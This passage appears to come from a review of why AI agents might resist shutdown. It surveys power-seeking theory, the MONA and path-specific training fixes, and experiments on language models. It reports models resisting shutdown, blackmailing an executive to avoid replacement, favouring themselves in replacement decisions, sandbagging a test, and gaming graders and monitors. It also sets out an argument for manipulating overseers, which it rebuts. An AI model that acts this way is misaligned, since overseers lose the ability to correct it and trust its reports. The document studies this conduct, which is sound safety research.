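In the second row, an agent in X can improve on any lottery available in Y by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others will therefore prefer X to Y, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach X.

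Survival usually fits the first or second row. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, and it could have produced roughly the same one by surviving and doing nothing. Suppose the agent in the four-outcome case can stay on and still switch itself off later with the same result. Staying on is then better for three quarters of goals and equally good for the rest. An agent that breaks ties at random stays on with probability 7/8.

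But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will do in all such cases. Suppose an agent faces four outcomes and can have one of two powers. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

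| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, three worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If most agents are easy to please, they will choose the first power, and if most are hard to please, they will choose the second. Tarsney's assumptions allow both possibilities. We need to know more about the agents' goals to say which power is greater in a way that predicts behaviour.

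The exception is an agent that could achieve absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer another situation, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of systems with a good chance of taking control of nearly everything. It is less useful for a system with powerful rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

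Tarsney also points out that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would go along with anybody's suggestion, each person has absolute power over the toppings. They can't all have that power once they want different things and won't give way. The same conflict arises when an operator wants to stop a system whose goals favor continuing.

### From useful to catastrophic

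Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2025), questions what it means for self-preservation to promote a goal. Some philosophers hold that an act promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely, while others think the act has to bring the world closer to matching the goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the alarming conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence.

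One problem with the first account is that "more likely" needs a baseline. Suppose our robot will finish its task with probability 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone, 1 if it disables the switch and 0 if the robot is off. Leaving the switch alone promotes the goal compared with being switched off, but hinders it compared with disabling the switch. Another is that many acts raise a goal's probability without being worth doing. Buying a lottery ticket makes one more likely to become rich, but this is no reason to spend one's savings on them. The theorems avoid both problems by comparing the expected utilities of the available options, so Sharadin's objection damages Bostrom's informal premise more than it damages the theorems.

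Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal realisation.** Things such as power would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. Similarly, an AI system with several goals may have some that conflict with self-preservation. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so an agent that pursues power in ordinary circumstances might not do so if it would cause one.

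The price matters even for an agent with no scruples. In the four-outcome case, suppose utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent has to give up an amount c to avoid shutdown and choose among A, B and C. The probability that it does so is

3/4 − c + c⁴/4

When avoiding shutdown carries no penalty, 75% of agents with random goals do so. The share falls to 55% when the penalty, c, is 0.2 and to 27% when c is 0.5. Self-preservation may therefore be useful to most agents with random goals while only a minority pursue it.

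Some researchers argue for catastrophic goal pursuit on the grounds that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that, by this definition, a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is also misaligned. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad thinks the known examples of misaligned goals are far less extreme. One agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests, but it was a very simple system.

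Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this shows only that the model could recognise the right answer. As with stated preferences generally, a model may act differently when its choices have consequences.

Thorstad is right that Turner and colleagues don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit. They prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. However, a system could resist being shut off without seeking great power, perhaps only because shutdown would keep it from finishing a spreadsheet. The relevant claim for self-preservation is therefore goal pursuit, which is much weaker than catastrophic goal pursuit.

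### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Few trained systems have optimal policies, and most real tasks are only partly observable. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a decision-making process is retargetable if changing its goal can change which option it chooses. If more of these changes redirect it towards staying on than towards shutdown, most goals lead it to stay on, however well or badly it pursues them. The paper shows that many kinds of decision-making meet the condition, and applies the result to policies learned in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

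This still leaves open which goals training produces. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that the system has learned a reward function drawn at random from all those for which its behaviour in training was optimal. They then put it in a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it visited in training, and let it choose between shutdown and carrying on.

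The rewards of the unvisited states had no effect on the system's behaviour in training, so swapping them produces another reward function that fits the training equally well. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can repeatedly collect the reward for a state it keeps returning to. Shutdown can therefore be optimal only if its reward is larger than that state's. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the larger one repeatedly, and shutdown is no longer optimal. With n such states to swap with, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions compatible with training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least three quarters when there are three such states.

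A state counts towards n only if the agent is patient enough. If it takes m steps to reach a state where the agent can then stay, the condition is

γ^(m−1) / (1 − γ) > 1

At γ = 0.9, this includes states up to 22 steps away. At γ = 0.5, it includes only those one step away.

The argument for self-preservation assumes that rewards aren't negative. A robot that loses a point for every step it runs may have an incentive to be turned off as soon as possible.

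The assumption that the goal is random is the hardest to accept. It implies that what a system learned in training has no influence on how it values new situations, but developers train systems so that what they learn will carry over. The theorem also doesn't apply if training includes shutdown, because training then constrains the reward for shutdown. Language models' training data includes text about shutdown, and developers can train them on requests to stop. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and call for research on how likely they are to hold. Their theorem shows that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out an incentive to avoid shutdown, but the fraction n/(n + 1) is not an estimate for any real system.

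### An argument without random goals

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid the problem of counting goals altogether. Clark argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, the possibility that people will stop or redirect the agent lowers its chance of success, whatever the goal is. If v is the probability that they intervene and L is the expected loss when they do, the agent expects to achieve

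X* − v × L

where X* is what it would expect if nobody ever intervened. For the robot with a task worth 10, this is 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8. Anything that lowers v without other effects is an improvement. Clark therefore replies to Gallow that the argument works for every goal in its scope and needs no probability distribution over goals.

The conclusion follows, mostly because Clark restricts which goals it covers. The goal must require the agent to keep operating, must not depend by its nature on human welfare, and must be "settled", meaning that the agent sees no benefit in being corrected. Clark acknowledges that the claim is "nearly analytic" under these conditions. In the four-outcome case, the restriction removes the six assignments in which shutdown is best, and the claim holds for the other 18. Gallow asked how likely an agent is to have a goal of the second kind, which Clark's argument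 doesn't establish.

Requiring a settled goal also excludes important cases. When the robot shared the operator's utility, each press of the switch prevented a loss of 20, so a lower v would have made things worse. Even an agent that is certain of its goal may value oversight if it expects people to catch its mistakes.

Clark accepts that an agent may have this incentive but no worthwhile way to act on it, as with the rarely pressed switch. The risk of failure can also make acting on the incentive not worthwhile. Suppose the robot's attempt to disable the switch reduces its utility by 1 and succeeds with a probability of 0.7, and the operator shuts the robot down whenever the attempt fails. Trying then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, compared with 8 for leaving the switch alone.

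Clark argues, in reply to Thorstad and others who expect concern for humans to restrain an agent, that an agent that values human welfare may still have a reason to manipulate the few people who can stop it, though it has no reason to eliminate humanity. Clark estimates that about 20,000 people work at the leading AI laboratories and their regulators, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If the agent adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, and manipulation harms only the people manipulated, then manipulating all 20,000 would reduce the total by only about 2.5 millionths, even if it destroyed their welfare completely.

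Whether the gain from manipulating overseers outweighs the harm depends on the agent's goal. If the loss of human control over AI counts as a harm to everyone, having fewer overseers no longer reduces the harm. If the goal rules out manipulation entirely, no gain can justify it. An agent that expects its overseers to correct its errors also loses that help when it manipulates them, however few they are.

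## Changing a design to remove an unwanted incentive

Every incentive in a diagram depends on a path, so a designer can remove an incentive by breaking its path. The designer can hide an observation from the system, stop the decision from affecting a variable, reward something else, or train over a shorter horizon. Each change tends to lower the system's maximum score, because the system could have used the broken path to score higher.

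### Removing an observation

The grade predictor responds to race because race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school is one of the predictor's inputs. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing that input. There is then no path from race to the prediction, so race can't have a response incentive.

Hiding the school from the predictor lowers its accuracy by exactly as much as observing the school had raised it. In the earlier example, where 80% of students from school A and 40% from school B get high grades, accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, because the predictor can now do no better than predict "high" for everybody.

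Race now has value of information, so another input that reveals race can bring the incentive back. Suppose two racial groups are the same size, and 90% of one group and 10% of the other attend school A. Then 76% of the first group and 44% of the second get high grades, and a predictor that knew each applicant's group would be right 66% of the time. If race affects where people live and postcodes reveal the group, a predictor that receives postcodes again has an incentive to respond to race.

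Hiding information can also remove responses that developers want. A system that can't observe a shutdown request has no incentive to obey it.

### Cutting the effect of the decision

A designer can instead keep the same inputs and stop the decision from affecting the variable in question. Training a share-price predictor only on historical prices does this, because its predictions cannot change past prices. The drawback is that the system never learns to use its influence, even where that would help.

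A recommender that learns from live users is harder to isolate, since the users keep reading the posts it recommends. David Krueger and colleagues tried moving each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it would rarely serve users whose tastes it had changed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that each recommender returns to the same group after a fixed number of steps. Swapping groups therefore weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

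### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues' redesign rewards the recommender for the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. An initially calm user clicks on neutral posts with probability 0.5 and on polarising posts with probability 0.4, so neutral posts are now optimal. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it selects posts that suit the user. But it gets 0.5 real clicks per post instead of the 0.8 it got by agitating people.

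As Kenton and colleagues objected, a model fitted to old click records may absorb the changed opinion. Suppose a fraction a of the records for polarising posts come from users whom earlier posts had already agitated. The model then predicts

0.4 × (1 − a) + 0.8 × a = 0.4 + 0.4a

clicks for a polarising post. Once a exceeds one quarter, this is more than 0.5 and polarising posts are optimal again. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

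### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise this redesign. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, because designers may have no acceptable ranking of beliefs to reward. The price of a share can be another, since the law may forbid moving it on purpose. The method rewards only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate variable Z:

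1. Choose a default action, and assume a policy for the system's later actions.
2. Estimate the values Z would take after the default action. Call them Z_default.
3. Score each available action a by the utility it would produce if Z took those values, whatever a really does to Z.
4. Train the system to maximise this score.

The score of action a is U(a, Z_default). Z_default doesn't depend on a, so no path runs from the action through Z to the score, and the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

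The default matters a great deal. In the recommender example, the two possible defaults give opposite results:

| Default posts | Opinion used for scoring | Score of neutral posts | Score of polarising posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Calm | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Polarising | Agitated | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt prefer that the designer simulate how Z would develop under a policy people trust. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how Z usually changes, or hold Z at its present value. The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks uses a fixed value of Z, as do agents that judge the future by their current reward function.

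When an agent acts over several time steps, experiments alone can't determine the right score. An action changes the rest of the environment, which then affects later rewards both directly and through Z. The score must include only the direct effect. To isolate it, the rest of the environment would need one value for its direct effect on rewards and another for its effect on Z. No experiment can give a variable two values at once, so designers need a simulator or extra assumptions.

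In the paper's first test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific score treats the person as still standing there, so the short route scores 0, and an agent trained on this score takes the long route and collects 1. If pushing someone into the river ought to carry a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's true result is −1 and the other agent's is still 1.

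The second agent adapts to the delicate variable, the person's position, without trying to change it. With 10% of its moves made random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, for an average reward of 1.43.

### Side effects remain possible

Removing an agent's incentive to affect something doesn't give the agent an incentive to leave it alone. Suppose the agent could raise its reward from 1 to 1.1 by cutting a corner on the long way, but doing so would knock the person into the river. The path-specific score of cutting the corner is 1.1, so the agent would do it. Utility indifference has the same limitation, which is why an indifferent robot won't repair its switch.

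Penalising every change to the person's position would prevent this, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop the person from walking away. Similarly, a recommender penalised for every change in a reader's opinions might hide news that would change the reader's mind.

Path-specific training is safe only if the delicate variable is what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. Stability is hard to prove, though a single harmful example is enough to disprove it.

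Their second experiment shows what happens without stability. They used Krueger and colleagues' simulation, in which neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click become more active. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. The researchers calculated these scores as if users' preferences had followed their default course. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

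All three ways of choosing the default reduced the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. Swapping groups of users slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

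### Shortening the horizon

Many unwanted strategies sacrifice something now for a gain later. The robot from the shutdown example loses 1 point of reward when it disables its switch and benefits only when it finishes its task. If training counted only the reward of the current step, disabling the switch would score −1 and the robot would not do it, but it would also have no reason to start the task.

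Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the first result without the second. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the system on one step at a time but adds an overseer's opinion of whether the action will be useful later:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later.
- MONA maximises the reward now plus the overseer's approval now.

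If the overseer approves of starting the task but not of disabling the switch, the robot has a reason only to start the task. MONA's diagram, unlike an ordinary agent's, leaves later rewards out of the utility for the current action, so there is no instrumental control incentive on later states. There is still one on the approval itself, so the agent may gain by misleading the overseer about a single action.

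The researchers tested MONA in three environments designed to encourage a system to cheat over several steps. Two of the environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in those the researchers used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training.

In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. They had told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. It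 is therefore hard to infer how large the difference would be in normal use.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers built the data so that income minus expenses predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A model that ignores nationality can therefore earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The model trained with MONA earned about that much. The model given ordinary training earned more, though a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality found almost none. It had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality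 on the applications, this model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's reward hardly changed.

The third environment was a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents that planned many steps ahead blocked the camera, and the MONA agent did not. MONA also removed this behavior from an agent that started out with it, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

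How the overseer decides what to approve is crucial. In the loan task, the cheating came back when approval was based on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary, because the summary could influence that decision. Approval that depends on outcomes restores the path from the action through later events to the utility. Approval can also be inaccurate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the exact approval in the grid environment with learned classifiers and found a trade-off between safety and capability.

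MONA's main drawback is that it can miss good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. The loss depends on the overseer. They prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the future reward that the expert would expect to earn after the action, and that MONA is optimal if approval equals the future reward under an optimal policy.

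Even with perfect optimisation, MONA doesn't guarantee that a system won't cheat over several steps. The system may happen to take the first step of a cheat because that step also looks good by itself. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

### Rewarding honest answers

Approval is only as reliable as the overseer's judgment, which also limits attempts to train a system to report what it believes. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. If a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their wrong calls, the referee is honest but not truthful. If a system is capable enough and its observations determine the answer,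 the honest answer is also the true one, so rewarding true answers would reward honesty.

But developers can reward only answers that an evaluator judges to be true. In the earlier example, the evaluator is an engineer who labels code as correct or faulty. If the engineer mislabels 10% of programs at random, honest answers still earn 0.9 on average, and no other policy does better. If the engineer instead overlooks 80% of a certain kind of bug, calling such code correct earns 0.8 and honestly calling it faulty earns 0.2, so every fully capable system gives the dishonest answer. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake like this learnable, because the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth.

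An impossibility theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An honest system and one that agrees with the evaluator then earn the same reward in training, so a training method that doesn't favor one of two equally capable systems may produce either. Changing the reward doesn't help if the new reward still depends only on the system's answers and the evaluator's opinion of them.

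The theorem assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that each question is about the value of one of these variables, and that the system is never wrong about its direct observations. The result about learnable mistakes also requires some of Richens and Everitt's conditions, including that the answer doesn't affect the utility through the environment.

Indifference is the most important assumption. The theorem shows that honesty isn't certain, but not that dishonesty is likely. A real training method may favour either honest or dishonest systems, and the diagram doesn't show which. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. This feedback could depend on what the system believes as well as what it answers.

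### Rechecking the new diagram

Any of these changes can open a path that wasn't there before or make an old one matter. The designer should therefore repeat the analysis on the new design:

1. Redraw the diagram with every added component, such as a click model or an overseer, and everything that influences it.
2. Look for a directed path from the decision through the protected variable to a utility node.
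3. Rebuild the minimal reduction from the full set of information links, then look for a directed path from each sensitive variable to the decision.
4. List the variables that the decision still affects, including those with no path to utility, and check them for side effects by simulation or experiment.

The third step has to start from the full set of links because removing one observation can make another useful. Suppose the developers of the fitness system hide the step count to stop recommendations from depending on how active a person is. The system still receives the walking distance, which the tracker estimates from the step count. That estimate was useless while the system had the step count, but now it is evidence about activity. A path still runs from activity through the step count and the estimate to the recommendation.

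For the recommender, the first two steps depend on how often developers refit the click model. If they fit it once, before the recommender shows any posts, no path runs from the posts through the user's changed opinion to predicted clicks. If they refit it every week on new clicks, a path runs from this week's posts through opinions and clicks to next week's model and reward. Training on one week's reward at a time removes the incentive to exploit that path. But the refitted model will still predict more clicks for polarising posts if this week's posts happened to agitate people, and the next version of the recommender will learn from those predictions.

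## Comparing the predictions with how trained systems behave

An agent that maximises expected utility resists shutdown when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that somebody will otherwise shut it down, L is the utility it would lose, and c is the price of resisting. (This assumes that resistance always works.) For the robot with a task worth 10, p × L is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the price is 1, so it disables the switch.

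Researchers can test three predictions of this formula on trained systems. Resistance should increase with the utility lost to shutdown, decrease with the utility lost by resisting, and stop when shutdown no longer affects the goal. For example, if another machine would finish the robot's task with probability f, L falls to 10(1 − f), and the robot leaves the switch alone once f is above one half.

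A language model might resist shutdown for other reasons, which predict different results:

| Explanation | What should change resistance | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues its task | Whether shutdown harms the task; the price of resisting | The AI's name; threats to its existence |
| Its instructions are unclear | Stating which instruction comes first; proof of who sent the request | How much the task loses, once the priority is clear |
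| It imitates text about AI | Resemblance to a story; the AI's name; threats to its existence | Whether somebody else will finish the work |
| Training reinforced a habit of carrying on | More training of the same kind | Whether finishing still serves a purpose |

A system could also value its own survival as an end in itself. Its L would then depend on whether shutdown was permanent, even if shutdown did not harm the task.

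### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs, but in only 7 of 100 when instructed to allow shutdown.

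Palisade later tested thirteen models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Grok 4 resisted about 90% of the time despite a strong instruction. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of its instructions, which may explain the difference.

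Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, repeated the experiment at Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,000 runs for each version:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
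| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's rates, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any delay as non-compliance, even an attempt to save work. Their clearest instruction also explained how to comply. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs.

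The utility-based account predicts compliance after the task, since L is then zero. But unclear instructions would produce the same result, because no task remains to conflict with the shutdown. The third version is more informative because shutdown would disrupt the maths task as much as before. A system with a fixed goal of finishing the problems should therefore still resist, while a system whose goal is to do what the user wants should comply. The fourth version shows that any desire to survive was too weak to override a clear instruction.

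A critic replied in the discussion that the models might well recognise that staying on helps them finish a task, but care more about explicit instructions. One investigator distinguished a model that resists shutdown because of a task it has just received from one that has learned to preserve itself in general, and saw no evidence here of general self-preservation. The critic considered task-driven resistance worrying enough, since a system with a new goal in every conversation could work out each time that shutdown would interfere with that goal.

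In an influence diagram, an arrow from the instructions to the utility node means that the instructions determine the agent's goal, so developers can write limits into them. The investigator thought this would make the worst outcomes much easier to avoid, but the critic doubted that anyone could list every harmful strategy in advance.

### Doubts about who is asking

A model may also resist because it can't tell an operator's request from an attacker's. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave models a tool for verifying the sender. They inserted stop requests, in six wordings, at ten points in each of 100 recorded software tasks from two sets and 50 recorded conversations with developers. They ran 63,000 tests across seven current models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the first set of tasks, 3.6% on the second and 1.4% in the conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B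 had the highest rate, 11.7% on the second set.

Without the verification procedure, rates on that second set were much higher for some models: 23% instead of 0% for Claude Fable 5, 29% instead of 4% for Kimi K3, and 48% instead of 12% for Qwen. The earlier version also didn't name a trusted operator, so the difference may come from the whole procedure rather than the tool alone. Some of this resistance is caution that operators would want. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in data, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

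Doubts about the sender can't explain all of the non-compliance, however. In the developer conversations, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine.

Biyani and colleagues' results also offer some support for the prediction about L. In all three settings, models resisted least when the message announced that the task had been cancelled, so that stopping would lose nothing. In the developer conversations, they resisted 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. But the messages differed in other ways too, and at such low rates a few responses make a large difference.

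### Threats of replacement

In a 2025 study, Anthropic put 16 models in a fictional company that planned to replace them and gave them a chance to blackmail the executive responsible. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

In one version, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and described the replacement as having the same goals as they did. For an agent that cares only about those goals, L is then zero, or negative if the replacement is better at achieving them. Most models still blackmailed the executive. This counts against a purely task-based explanation, though some models distrusted the description, so from their point of view L was not zero. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that the scenarios made harmful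 action the only way for a model to preserve its goal. The models may therefore have treated the scenario as a puzzle to solve.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later investigated, in *Teaching Claude Why*, whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover these situations. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. They concluded that Claude had mostly fallen back on what it had learned from text about AI, and had treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story.

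Their best evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though a name doesn't change what the agent stands to lose. They also trained models on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because teaching a model better values could reduce blackmail whatever caused it.

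Kutasov and colleagues also found that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, which makes it less likely that this stage reinforced a bad habit. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites older evidence to the contrary, a 2023 finding that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. That finding concerns stated preferences, and the models are now several generations old.

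The 2025 blackmail rates no longer describe the leading models. *From 8B to frontier*, a forum post about tests of 22 models, reports rates of 0–1% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, even when the prompt said nobody would check their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 still reached 100% in a scenario where it could let someone die. Low rates on a well-known test are hard to interpret because newer models may have read about it. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on very similar scenarios lowered the measured rate without improving behaviour in different situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 this way, but not its later models.

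### Replacement decisions without a story

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used a less dramatic scenario in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They showed 23 models benchmark scores for a deployed system and a slightly better candidate, and asked whether to replace the deployed system. Each model answered 1,000 such questions twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. They measured how often a model favoured the system whose role it was playing both times.

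The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 78% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent that cared only about the company's results would give the same answer in both roles.

The rate fell as the candidate's lead grew. This fits the prediction that an agent is less inclined to stay when staying sacrifices more, if the sacrifice is the performance the company gives up. The rate also fell when the prompt called the candidate a fine-tuned version of the deployed system, from 77% to 68% for one Qwen model and from 33% to 17% for its reasoning version. An agent that expects its successor to carry on its work should object less to being replaced.

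Another possible explanation is that the models argued for whichever side they were given, as a lawyer does. A model in the candidate role has no existing position to preserve, so recommending itself wouldn't be self-preservation. However, the models mostly gave the same answers as candidates that they gave as neutral judges, and the deployed role was usually the one that changed their verdict. Low rates of apparent self-preservation can also mislead. In a separate comparison using real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by weaker models, so it may simply have been deferential. In all these cases, the models only answered questions, and their answers had no consequences for them.

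### Changing the incentives directly

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, measured how agents responded when only the incentives or the rules changed. They gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Some shortcuts involved avoiding a shutdown, while others involved taking resources. Each condition had 210 runs:

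| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Success critical, and a threat to the agent's existence | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

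The models hardly ever took a useless shortcut, even when it was permitted, and they broke the rules most often when there was no other way to finish. Both results support the utility-based account, in which the agent's goal is to finish the task. Threatening the agent's existence had no visible effect, which counts against explaining the behaviour by a desire to survive or by imitation of stories about AI. Vague rules also affected the behaviour, so unclear instructions explain part of it.

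A system whose only goal was to complete the task would have taken the shortcut every time the official procedure was blocked. The models refrained in 82% of those runs, so something else, such as respect for the rules, usually outweighed completing the task. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases of taking the shortcut, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found that the agent's own fate played a larger role in its behavior. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves the agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown or reporting its own fault. Across 6,944 runs with 15 models, agents resisted in 26% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

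For twelve of the scenarios, the researchers wrote versions that changed one feature at a time. These are approximate rates for three of the changes, with about 500 runs in each row:

| Version | Resisted and blocked the decision | Resisted, citing its own fate | Resisted, citing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Restriction instead of permanent deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
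| Others can do the work without the agent | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| An outside reviewer reads the full record | 20% | 10% | 9% |

The third row tests L directly. In the original version of one scenario, the work had only about a 30% chance of getting done without the agent. In a version where others could reliably do it, resistance on behalf of the task fell by half, as the utility-based account predicts. Resistance that cited the agent's own fate did not change in that version, and fell only when the agent no longer faced deletion. A single utility node for the task can't explain both results.

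In another comparison, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score meant deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. The agents could have wanted to survive, or they could have been imitating stories in which AIs want to survive. A simple version of the imitation explanation predicts more resistance in more dramatic scenarios, but exaggerating the consequences to the point of disaster reduced blocking by six percentage points.

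Other agents protected something besides themselves. A coding agent asked to delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. Agents also saved an ordinary tool from a cost cut at least as often as they saved themselves.

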